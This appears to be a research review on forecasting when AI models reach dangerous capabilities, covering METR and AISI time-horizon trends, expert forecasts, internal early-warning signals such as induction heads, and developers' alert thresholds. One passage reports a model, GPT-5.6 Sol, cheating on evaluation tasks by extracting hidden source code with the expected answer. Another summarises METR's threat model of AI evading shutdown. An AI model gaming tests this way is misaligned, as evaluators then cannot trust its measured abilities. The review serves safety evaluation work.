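Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematical ability). Fitting one line to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and another to all other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the test supports a faster recent trend but doesn't show how fast future progress will be.

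The fourth measure, based on the programming benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and recent training has not focused on this setting. Epoch AI notes that the other three measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can easily use reinforcement learning. The faster trend is therefore more plausible for hacking than for laboratory biology, where checking an answer may take weeks.

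The test is slow to give warning. Reasoning models appeared in late 2024, METR suspected a speed-up some months later, and Epoch AI published its result in April 2026. With a doubling time of 89 days, horizons double about six times in 18 months. There may now be another change to detect. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found Anthropic's scores on its own version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before.

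### How past extrapolations turned out

AI models improved somewhat faster in 2025 than METR's original seven-month doubling time predicted. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* compared that trend with four of the year's models, from o3 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and found that the models reached the predicted task lengths one to three months early.

AI 2027, a widely read scenario published in April 2025, overestimated progress by assuming that each doubling of the time horizon would take less time than the last. Commenters under tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025) compared it with GPT-5. The scenario predicted a top score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair, by the end of August 2025, when the best model scored about 75%. It also predicted an 80% time horizon of four hours by the end of the year, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes. Opus 4.6, in February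 2026, reached only about an hour.

METR made a more cautious forecast in its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, estimating an upper bound on what OpenAI's models might do within six months if the trend held. It used a bootstrap to estimate many plausible growth rates and starting time horizons for those models. It also moved the starting date back, because OpenAI might have been using an equally capable model internally before the release. METR took the 97.5th percentile of the resulting projections as its worst case, which was a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026.

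The OpenAI models that METR measured in the next few months stayed well below this. Akimov, in *AGI Progress Journal*, lists GPT-5.2 at 394 minutes and GPT-5.3-Codex at 390, both before METR's correction. But Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, and METR could establish only that its horizon was at least 16 hours. This didn't contradict the projection, which concerned OpenAI's models, but anyone who had treated it as a limit for the whole industry would have been wrong within five months. METR's tracker lists GPT-5.5 among the models without a published horizon, so the bound remains untested for OpenAI's strongest model of that spring.

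Benchmark scores cannot keep doubling, so forecasting them requires a different method. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) uses a model's release date to predict its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two answers, then converts that rating into a benchmark score with an S-shaped curve. In tests on older models, this method had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from the release date.

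"Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" predicted that the best agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified by January 2026 and pass 90% around March, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027 for passing 90%. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and 93.9% for Mythos Preview in April 2026. The January forecast was about six points too high, while the predicted date for passing 90% was only weeks too early. A developer watching the scores over the winter could have concluded that progress had stalled, because the 13-point gain came from a single model in April.

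Pimpale and colleagues also show how much a forecast date depends on elicitation. With simple tools and little effort, they expected agents to pass 90% in January 2028, almost two years later than with the best publicly known methods. An organisation that tests models with simple tools and doesn't correct for this could wrongly set its schedule by the later date.

Pimpale and colleagues' forecast for RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, was much vaguer. They expected agents to match experts around December 2026, but their interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide to be much help in deciding when to start building safeguards. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 was passing four of the five tasks in 86% to 100% of attempts, by METR's pass mark. That pass mark differs from the score used in the forecast, but the result suggests that the forecast's central date was too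 late.

AISI had to revise its estimate of how fast AI hacking ability is growing within a few months. It measures this ability by the 80% time horizon on its shorter hacking challenges. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it estimated that the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend. A planner whose alert was set at a quarter of the threshold, two doublings below it, would have expected 16 months of lead time based on the November estimate and a little over nine based on the February one.

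AISI checked whether its 4.7-month estimate depended on any single model by leaving out one model at a time, and the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This was a good test of the fit to past models, but it couldn't show whether the trend would continue, and the next two models performed far better than the trend line predicted. AISI says it can't yet tell whether they are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

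These extrapolations were wrong in both directions. A developer who relied on AI 2027's early dates would have prepared too soon, while one who relied on the estimates of slow progress in hacking would have been unprepared.

### When models outgrow the test

A logistic curve can show where a model's success falls off only if the model fails enough tasks. If it passes nearly every task, including the longest, a curve with a 30-hour horizon may fit about as well as one with a 300-hour horizon. The upper end of the interval then becomes very large, and the curve's position depends on a few failures that may come from faulty tasks.

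METR saw this limit approaching. To estimate the longest time horizon its tests could measure, in November 2025 it considered a hypothetical agent that matched the best result any model had achieved on each task. That agent's horizon was about ten hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without seven tasks that seemed broken. METR's worst-case projection for April was therefore close to the longest horizon its tests could measure.

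The larger task set of January 2026 had 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only five of those 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even this set nearly saturated. On 8 May, METR added Mythos Preview to its public chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Some forecasts cannot be scored because the tasks used to measure time horizons are too short. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* used Anthropic's index to predict a 50% horizon of around 40 hours for Mythos Preview. METR's longest task takes less than 30 hours, so its chart could not show whether that prediction was more accurate than one of 20 or 100 hours.

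Cheating also matters more near the top of a test. GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR evaluated in June 2026, cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimates of its horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating. That range covers more than four and a half doublings, or over 13 months of progress on the fast trend. If an alert level were set at 40 hours, whether the model reached it would depend entirely on the scoring rule. The effect was much smaller for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max seven months earlier, when counting cheated passes as successes raised the estimate only from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes.

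Models reached the top of AISI's hacking tests at about the same time. Only six of the challenges take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task, and it could not have calculated a time horizon without that limit because models would have succeeded too often. The limit keeps results comparable over time, but it also makes AISI's published trend understate what an attacker with a larger token budget could do with the same model.

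Evaluators can write longer tasks, although timing people on a task that lasts weeks is slow and expensive. In September 2026, METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 with five difficult tasks relevant to AI research, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. METR published its next general update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), on 20 November. The update adds much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Results differed between tasks in ways that a single trend line would hide. Progress remained exponential on several capabilities, but when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful, and models were also worse than people at scoring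 philosophical arguments.

### Forecasts by people

Experts can account for factors that a fitted line leaves out, such as a shortage of chips or a new training method, but their record on AI so far gives little reason to prefer their dates to extrapolated ones. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed biology and biosecurity experts for *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. Most expected AI to match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by the time the institute published the results.

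In the same survey, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI had reached abilities of this kind. These figures give policymakers an estimate of how much an indicator should change their view of the danger, which a trend line cannot provide. But the experts gave their estimates before the randomized trial in which access to models had no large effect on novices' laboratory work. They may have overestimated how much the test score raises the risk, as well as how long AI would take to reach it.

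People who work with time horizons every day also underestimate progress. Early in 2026, a METR staff member forecast that year's progress in software engineering. The longest measured horizon was then about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the staff member writes that the forecasts already seemed "much too conservative" a month later.

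The institute's 2026 panels concern AI in general. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert put artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional forecasting record, put it at 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. AGI here means AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. A model could cross a threshold for hacking or biological weapons decades before meeting that definition. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

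### From a benchmark trend to a named danger

Forecasting harm from a time horizon requires a further argument, even if the time-horizon forecast is accurate. METR lays out this argument unusually explicitly in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It considered two dangers: AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast, and AI that can obtain resources and evade shutdown on its own. Most of its projections put the upper bound on time horizons over the following six months below 20 hours, and METR argued that models within that bound would be too unreliable to pose either danger.

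AI can't make a researcher's coding ten times as fast if reading and correcting the AI's code takes more than a tenth of the time the researcher would need to write it. To reach tenfold acceleration, the researcher would have to hand over nearly everything with little checking. METR thought this unlikely for a model that still failed more than half of 20-hour tasks. This is a reasonable argument that a 20-hour horizon is too short for tenfold acceleration, but it doesn't establish what horizon would be long enough.

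METR treats benchmark results as a rough upper bound on practical ability, because its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing from data released by OpenAI and Google that AI's abilities on real research tasks are far below what the benchmark trends suggest, and that the gap is widening.

The OpenAI figures reported by iXBT support the first half of his claim. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March 2026, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. If success falls with task length as it did for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, both pairs of figures imply that the 50% horizon on real work rose from about 40 minutes to between two and a half and three hours. That is far below the 16 hours or more that METR measured for Mythos Preview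 in the spring.

But the same rough calculation gives a doubling time of three to four months, similar to METR's. Naam bases his claim of much slower growth on tasks that agents complete 80% of the time, and on the shorter period from June to October. OpenAI points out that employees may change which tasks they give to agents as the agents improve, which weakens both readings. If they hand over harder work, the success rate will understate progress. On this evidence, agents' performance on real research seems to lag behind their performance on the benchmark by at least several months, but it is too early to say that the gap is growing.

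The lag may be shorter for hacking, because an attacker usually finds out quickly whether an exploit has worked, which makes hacking more like a benchmark task than like choosing a research direction. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models, so the average is a poor guide to any one kind of work. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

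For many dangers, the threshold is more uncertain than the trend. If the dangerous time horizon could be anywhere from 40 to 640 hours, the range covers four doublings, or about a year on METR's fast trend and more than two years on its slow one, before allowing for any error in the slope. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% would have added 2.4 doublings for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, or about seven months on the fast trend. AISI likewise says that its measurements do not show when AI will reach any particular capability threshold.

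## Measurements inside the model

Trends across finished models give a rough date by which some model may cross a threshold, but a developer also wants to know about the model it is training. The developer can examine each checkpoint's weights and internal activity as well as its answers. If a network develops the internal mechanisms for an ability before the ability shows in its answers, internal measurements could give an earlier warning than any behavioural test.

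A new ability is likely to start forming inside a model before it affects the output. The ability may need several parts of the network to work together, so the first part can form without changing the output. A new way of solving a problem can also develop alongside an old one that still determines the answers. Researchers have observed both in small models.

### Grokking and progress measures

Some networks memorise their training examples and then, long afterwards, abruptly become able to solve new ones, which researchers call grokking. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside a network during the delay. They trained a small transformer, the type of network used for language models, to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The network was trained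 on 30% of all possible pairs and soon got these right, but it did badly on the rest until it had gone through the training data about 10,000 times, when its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100%.

Nanda and colleagues examined the weights and found that the trained network treats each number as a position on a circle, like an hour on a clock face with 113 hours, and adds by rotating. It gives every possible answer c to the sum a + b a score of roughly:

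score(c) = Σ α_k cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), summed over a few values of k

For the correct answer, a + b − c is a multiple of 113, so every cosine equals 1 and the score is as high as it can be. For a wrong answer, the cosines take different values and partly cancel out. The network used only five values of k, which Nanda and colleagues call its key frequencies.

Knowing the method let the researchers build progress measures, which are numbers that change gradually while a mechanism forms. For the "restricted loss", they kept only the key frequencies in the network's output and measured the error, which falls as the new method improves. For the "excluded loss", they removed only the key frequencies and measured the error on the training examples, which rises as the network comes to rely on the new method instead of its memory.

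The network memorised its examples in the first 1,400 passes through the data. Over the next 8,000 passes, a new circuit, a group of components that together carry out a computation, was forming. The excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall during this period, but the ordinary error stayed flat on both old and new examples. The error on new examples dropped suddenly only after pass 9,400, as the network lost its memorised answers. By then, the circuit had been forming for about 85% of the time before the drop.

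The memorised answers disappeared because of weight decay, a part of training that steadily pushes weights towards zero. Rotation solves the problem with smaller weights than memorisation does, so weight decay favours it. Networks trained without weight decay or some similar pressure did not grok.

Nobody could have used those 8,000 passes as a warning, however, because Nanda and colleagues got the key frequencies from the finished network and then applied the measures to earlier checkpoints. They also say they can't predict when the jump will come. The measures change smoothly, and no known value marks the point at which behaviour changes, so researchers have no alert level to use. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, that grokking experiments differ from the pretraining of language models in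 the amount of data, the weight decay and the number of passes. Researchers have not shown that the numbers from these experiments also hold for language models.

### Induction heads

Language models provide an example closer to practice. An attention head is a component that moves information from earlier tokens in a text to later ones, and an induction head is an attention head that lets the model continue a repeated pattern. Suppose a text mentions "Dr Okafor" and later reaches "Dr" again. To predict "Okafor", the model needs two heads:

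1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head adds to each position a record of the token just before it. The position of "Okafor" now carries the information that it came after "Dr".
2. In a later layer, the induction head looks for a position that came after "Dr", finds "Okafor" and raises its probability as the next word.

The previous-token head forms first, and on its own it does not let the model continue a pattern.

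*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes how Olsson and colleagues found this sequence in 2022. They analysed 34 transformers, and every one with more than one layer changed abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. They detected the change by comparing a model's loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th, which measures how much the model benefits from the extra context. The benefit was less than 0.15 nats before the change and about 0.4 afterwards. A nat is a unit of loss based on natural logarithms, so a benefit of 0.4 nats means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times the probability (e^0.4). The overall training loss showed only a small bump.

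Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture so that it supplied the previous-token head's contribution from the start. Barez and colleagues explain that one-layer models then learned to use earlier context in a way they otherwise never do, and deeper models learned it sooner. This is stronger evidence than exists for most behavioural precursors, because the researchers manipulated the precursor and the timing of the ability changed.

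In larger public models, the previous-token head also appears before the ability to copy repeated text. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, examined checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo, two model families published for research. After 1 billion tokens of training, OLMo-2 had the head but could not copy. It could copy by the next checkpoint compared, at 21 billion tokens. Five series of Pythia models had the head but not the ability at 1.07 billion tokens, and had both at 2.1 billion. The checkpoints are too far apart to measure a lead time.

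Barez and colleagues describe similar sequences for other abilities. In one type of language model, attention heads that follow grammatical structure formed before the model improved on a grammar test, and suppressing them delayed the improvement. In another study, circuits for recalling facts formed while the model's factual knowledge was still on a plateau.

Part of a delay can also come from the readout, the last step of the computation, which turns a network's internal state into probabilities for the next token. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) points out that the internal state and the readout can develop at different times, so the internal state might contain a useful distinction before the readout can express it. An improvement in the answers doesn't show which of the two has changed.

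### Signals that don't require a known circuit

Evaluators can use a previous-token head as a warning only if they already know that it matters. Researchers have therefore looked for signals they can use without knowing the mechanism.

Oscillation in the training loss may be an early sign of grokking. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on arithmetic tasks like those Nanda and colleagues used, with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. They removed the slow trend from each loss curve, measured how strong the remaining oscillations were over the first 400 steps, and compared this with accuracy on new examples after 10,000 steps. The settings with strong early oscillations were largely those under which the network later grokked.

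Checking for the oscillations lets a researcher abandon unpromising settings after 4% of the training, but it predicts only whether a network will grok, not when. Notsawo and colleagues found that high learning rates can strengthen the oscillations without leading to grokking. They did not calculate how often the signal would give a false alarm.

The local learning coefficient is a more general measure. It describes how many ways there are to change a network's weights without making its predictions worse. Take all the settings of the weights close to the current one whose loss is at most ε higher, and let V(ε) be the volume they fill. As ε shrinks towards zero, the volume shrinks as:

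V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (log(1/ε))^(m − 1)

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. The constant m is 1 in simple cases, so the last factor disappears. Suppose a network has two weights and its loss rises with the square of each. The allowed region is a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ is 1. If the second weight has no effect on the loss, the region is a strip of width 2√ε, so λ is ½. A lower coefficient therefore means the network is effectively simpler. Researchers estimate the coefficient by repeatedly making small random changes to the weights and measuring how much the loss rises on average.

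Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked this coefficient while they trained a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. They used plateaus in its curve to divide training into five stages, then looked for what changed in each stage.

| Training steps | What the model developed |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | Predictions from the current token alone |
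| 900 to 6,500 | Common phrases of three or four tokens |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

During the second stage, the heads that later formed the induction circuit were already passing information to one another, before the model's outputs or attention patterns had measurably changed. This suggests that even the previous-token head has a precursor.

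The coefficient can detect a change nobody was looking for, but researchers must still work out what has changed. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large developments to produce separate plateaus. They also found the plateaus by smoothing a completed curve, whereas someone watching a run in progress would have to recognise a plateau before seeing what followed it. According to Barez and colleagues, nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict a change before it happened.

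Spectral measures describe how strongly a network's weights or activity vary in different directions. *Logic Before Language* (2026) cites work that uses these measures to divide language model pretraining into three phases. Hennick and Corlouer (2026) derived spectral warning signals for four kinds of abrupt change, but according to Howe, they did not report lead times or false-alarm rates.

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) includes a check for false alarms. In all six runs that grokked, the order of the training updates first began to matter much more, then the weight matrices became more aligned with one another, and then the network grokked. The signal raised no false alarms in six control runs. This is encouraging, but with only six control runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39% at 95% confidence.

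Howe's experience with a spectral signal is a reason for caution. The signal seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning before grokking, but it raised false alarms on new runs. It was mainly detecting the changes Howe had made to the training procedure to shift when grokking occurred.

### From detection to forecasting

Most of these results come from researchers who already knew the change had happened. They could study the finished network, choose a measure that tracks the change, and trace that measure back through earlier checkpoints. Barez and colleagues conclude that nearly all the evidence for internal early warnings is retrospective in this way. A forecaster must fix the measure and the alert level in advance, predict a range of dates while the ability is still absent, and count false alarms in runs where the ability never appears.

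Howe tried to meet this standard for induction. The main experiment used 30 two-layer transformers trained on an artificial language that contained repeated passages. The models differed only in their random seed, which sets chance elements of training such as the starting weights. Howe counted the ability as present when a model's advantage on repeated text reached 2 nats (about seven times the probability on the correct token) in two consecutive tests. The alarm went off when a previous-token head in the first layer reached a score of 0.10.

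The ability appeared after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps, depending on the run. The order in which the runs triggered the alarm nearly matched the order in which they later acquired the ability, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (95% confidence interval 0.911 to 0.995). The alarm came a median of 975 steps before the ability, about 15% of the training needed to reach it.

An alarm based on the training loss did equally well on rank correlation, but its median lead time was only 50 steps, and in at least one run it went off after the ability had appeared. This happened even though Howe had chosen the best possible alert level for it in hindsight. The loss alarm was therefore detecting the change as it happened. Rank correlation alone is not enough to score an indicator, because an alarm can put the runs in the right order and still leave no time to act.

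Howe then used the delays in 15 of the runs to forecast that the ability would arrive between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm, aiming to be right 90% of the time. The forecast was right in all of the other 15 runs. A forecast based only on the settings would have had a range of 1,750 steps, about six times as wide.

Howe then tested the rule in settings not used to choose it, recording the rule publicly before starting each test. With a wider model and less repetition in the data, the ability appeared within the predicted interval in 10 of 10 runs. With a new language, it did so in 9 of 10.

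The fixed delay did not survive every change, however. Halving the learning rate made the gap between alarm and ability 2.27 times as long, and halving the amount of data in each training step made it 2.35 times as long. Howe noticed that the ratio of the two times was steadier. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at a median of 0.843 of the time to the ability, and half of the runs fell between 0.825 and 0.865. The new rule was therefore:

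time of ability ≈ 1.19 × time of alarm

Howe fixed an interval of 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time and tested it at a learning rate that no earlier run had used. The interval was right in all 5 runs.

This rule is more robust but much less precise. For an alarm at step 6,000, it predicts the ability will arrive between steps 6,660 and 8,160, an interval of 1,500 steps instead of 300. That is nearly as wide as the range of times in the original 30 runs. The ratio is therefore most useful when a change of settings has made the usual timing unreliable. Howe has no established explanation for why the ratio is about 0.84.

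### False alarms in runs that could never succeed

To measure false alarms, Howe trained more models that could not acquire the ability. Some had no repeated text in their training data, so they had nothing to learn it from, and others had only one layer, so they could not form the two-part circuit. The previous-token head gave no false alarms in the main experiment's 15 runs with these models.

Howe suspected that this test was too easy. In the original language, looking at the previous token helped a model little unless the text contained repetition, so training put no pressure on the blocked models to form the head. Howe therefore designed a language in which the previous token helps predict the next one even without repetition. In this language, the same alarm went off in all 10 blocked runs.

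The revised alarm required both a previous-token head and a slight improvement on repeated text, well below the level that counted as having the ability. This behavioural signal was also unreliable by itself, and went off too early in 2 of the 10 runs that later succeeded. The combined alarm gave no false positives in the 10 blocked runs. Across the 10 successful runs, the order of the alarms exactly matched the order in which the ability arrived, and the median lead time was 1,900 steps.

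The failure occurred because a previous-token head is necessary for induction in these models but also has other uses, so a model can develop one without ever learning to copy. Similar failures are likely with dangerous capabilities, because their parts will probably have harmless uses too. For example, a circuit for finding errors in code would help a model repair software long before it could help anyone attack a network.

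Howe reports no false alarms in a total of 33 blocked runs when the alarm used the right combination of signals. By the same calculation, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 9%. Pooling the runs also favors the alarm, since most came from the easier languages. For the 10 runs in the difficult language alone, the rate could be as high as 26%.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* is a preprint by a single author, Howe, who registered the predictions as dated entries in a self-controlled public code repository, not with an independent registry. But the paper reports many failed predictions, including the false alarms that caused its main rule to fail. The experiments needed only one consumer graphics card, so other researchers could repeat them cheaply.

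### Why one run is a poor guide to another

Smaller or earlier training runs can be an unreliable guide to when an ability will appear in a frontier model, as Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size that differed only in their random seed.

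The tasks were simple, such as completing a repeated string of numbers or giving the next entry in a numbered list. Models of the same size learned a task at widely different times, and some of the smaller models never learned it. On average, larger models learned earlier and more reliably. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned to complete the repeated string. The probability of the correct answer stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next, so even this fine-grained measure of behaviour would have given little warning.

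Baherwani and colleagues then tested what had changed. They took the first checkpoint that could do a task and recorded where each attention head attended. They imposed these patterns on the previous checkpoint, one head at a time, and selected the 16 heads that most raised the probability of the right answer. Transplanting all 16 patterns together recovered most of the missing performance. The earlier checkpoint could already do nearly everything the task required except attend to the right places.

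This is good evidence that attention patterns were the bottleneck, but the method can't yet forecast abilities. The patterns came from a checkpoint that already had the ability, and transplanting them made the ability appear only one checkpoint earlier, usually 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps. The main analysis also used one example per task, and other examples of the same task became solvable at different times. Baherwani and colleagues say it is an open question whether the results hold for larger models and more sophisticated abilities.

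Because the timing is random, earlier runs can only partly predict when a developer's next large model will acquire an ability. Suppose the developer has ten earlier runs and bases its schedule on the one that acquired the ability soonest. If the new run is no different in kind, each of the eleven is equally likely to be the earliest, so the new run has a 1 in 11 chance, about 9%, of acquiring the ability before any of the others did. The real chance is probably higher, since larger models tend to acquire abilities earlier.

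Other evidence suggests that the order in which abilities appear varies less than their timing. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) finds that models from several families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, acquire a set of skills in a fairly consistent order. Barez and colleagues likewise report that abilities usually appear at similar stages in different runs, although some runs differ substantially. This favours measuring a precursor in the run itself, because a run that develops an ability early should also develop its precursor early. The rank correlation in Howe's experiment shows this pattern, at least for induction.

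### What is missing for frontier models

Such a precursor would give much less warning than the 300 days a developer might need to prepare. If pretraining takes 90 days and Howe's ratio of 0.843 holds, the alarm would come 14 days before an ability that appears on the last day, and there would be less warning for abilities that appear sooner. *Learning to Read Out* notes that induction heads form 1% to 2% of the way through large models' training, which would leave three to seven hours of warning.

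The developer would have to pause training while it built safeguards. The warning would still be valuable, because it would come before anyone could steal or misuse a finished model with the dangerous capability. But Howe's ratio comes from one harmless ability in tiny models, and developers lack most of what they would need to use the method on a dangerous capability.

Nobody has published a precursor circuit for a dangerous capability. Researchers understand induction because it is simple, and Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to explain even modular addition. Helping with a biological weapon or breaking into a network presumably depends on many circuits. Some abilities may have no distinct precursor. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which many heads improved gradually and only their combined effect was abrupt. A computation can also move to different components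 during training, so someone monitoring a single head could lose track of it.

Developers also lack blocked runs, which are comparison runs in which the capability can't form. They usually train one frontier model at a time, and without blocked runs they cannot tell how often an alarm would go off when the capability is absent. The closest example at a larger scale comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who trained three models with 6.9 billion parameters on differently filtered data and showed that filtering could keep out knowledge related to biological hazards. They did this to make models safer, not to test alarms. Even if all three counted as blocked runs and none raised an alarm, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 5%, a developer would need 59 blocked runs without a false alarm, which is far too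 expensive with frontier models.

An alarm must also keep working when the training method changes. In a separate set of 466 grokking runs, Howe found a combination of signals that gave a median of 10,400 steps of warning with few false alarms. When Howe changed the training method, this alarm lost most of its lead time, because the signals that had suppressed false alarms no longer meant the same thing. A cruder signal that tracked what the network had learned still worked but gave more false alarms. Frontier developers change their methods with almost every model, and none of these experiments on grokking and induction covers reinforcement learning after pretraining.

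There appears to be no published case from 2025 or 2026 in which a developer used an internal measurement to warn of a dangerous capability in a frontier model. The closest result may be in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, which uses models of up to 13 billion parameters. A model tends to learn tasks with similar internal representations along similar curves, so the representations can help predict a task's learning curve without testing the model on that task. The paper suggests using its set of tasks to check whether a model is developing ahead of schedule, but the tasks are simple and harmless.

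Internal measurements of a model's propensities are closer to practical use. Barez and colleagues describe work on persona vectors, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to traits such as flattery or malice. Movement along these vectors tracks changes in a model's personality during fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning starts, developers can also use the vectors to identify training data likely to cause an unwanted change. These methods can help developers detect that a model is becoming more inclined to behave badly, but not that it is becoming more capable of causing harm.

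## What warning developers' alerts have given in practice

Developers who have warned that a dangerous capability was close have relied on tests of their models' abilities and on staff judgement about the next model. Some set an alert level in advance, while others publish a notice when they expect to reach a threshold.

### Alerts below a threshold

Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, evaluators run early-warning tests and set an alert threshold at the point where a model might reach the critical level before the next round of testing.

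This rule accounts for the time between tests but not the time needed to respond. The developer in the earlier example tests every 90 days and then needs 210 days to interpret the result, decide what to do and build safeguards. If its alert only just meets Google's definition, a model could cross the threshold within 90 days of the test that triggered the alert, at least 120 days before the safeguards are ready. Google could avoid this by setting the alert lower than its definition requires, or by starting work on the safeguards before any alert.

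In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a large Chinese research institute, and Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, published a framework that sets two lines for each danger. The red line marks the level of danger that the framework treats as intolerable, and the yellow line below it serves as the early warning. Developers can release a model below the yellow line with routine precautions. A model between the lines needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and developers should suspend the release or development of a model beyond the red line.

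The laboratory tested a range of models against these lines in 2025 and found that none had crossed a red line. No model had crossed the yellow line for hacking or for uncontrolled AI research, but most had crossed the one for persuasion, and the laboratory could not rule out that most had crossed the one for biological and chemical risks. An alert that most models set off does little to help decide which of them need attention. The results also do not show how long it takes a model to go from a yellow line to a red one, since none had reached a red line.

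OpenAI's framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a Critical one could open new routes. OpenAI has issued public warnings, and within two months of each one it decided that a model had reached the threshold or should be treated as if it had.

### From alert to determination

| Developer and danger | Alert | Model concerned | What followed | Days between |
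|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | 18 June 2025 | Future models | ChatGPT agent treated as High, 17 July 2025 | 29 |
| OpenAI, hacking | 10 December 2025 | Future models | GPT-5.3-Codex treated as High, 5 February 2026 | 57 |
| OpenAI, hacking | 7 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, already built | Astra designated Critical, 1 September 2026 | 25 |
| Google, hacking | June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, already built | Gemini 3 Pro still below the critical level, November 2025 | No crossing in about five months |
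| Anthropic, AI research | 2 November 2026 | None named | Threshold met on the basis of expected future models, 10 November 2026 | 8 |

The intervals in the last column tend to overstate the real lead times, because a company usually announces a designation when it launches a model, and the model has its abilities before then. ChatGPT agent existed before 17 July 2025, so if it did cross the threshold, it did so less than 29 days after the notice. Astra already existed when OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out the Critical level. Those 25 days therefore measure how long OpenAI took to decide, and Astra may have had the ability from the start.

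It is also unclear whether OpenAI's first two warnings were correct, because OpenAI treated both models as High as a precaution, without having established that they were. Similarly, Webull, an investment platform, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic now acts as though its models can significantly help people who seek chemical or biological weapons. This caution is sensible when missing a threshold could lead to many deaths, but without a confirmed crossing, nobody can check whether the alert was correct.

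Google's alert had a different outcome. Google thought that revisions of Gemini 2.5 Pro over the next few months might reach the critical level for hacking, so it sped up its work on safeguards. Gemini 3 Pro also passed the alert threshold that November but didn't reach the critical level. If "a few months" means three or four, the alert was a false alarm. It probably wasted little work, because Google would have needed the safeguards eventually.

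All of the intervals are much shorter than the 300 days in the earlier example. OpenAI could prepare before it told the public, so the dates understate how much time its staff had. They are a better measure of the warning given to outsiders such as hospitals and software companies, which might need to strengthen their defences.

### A threshold for the pace of progress

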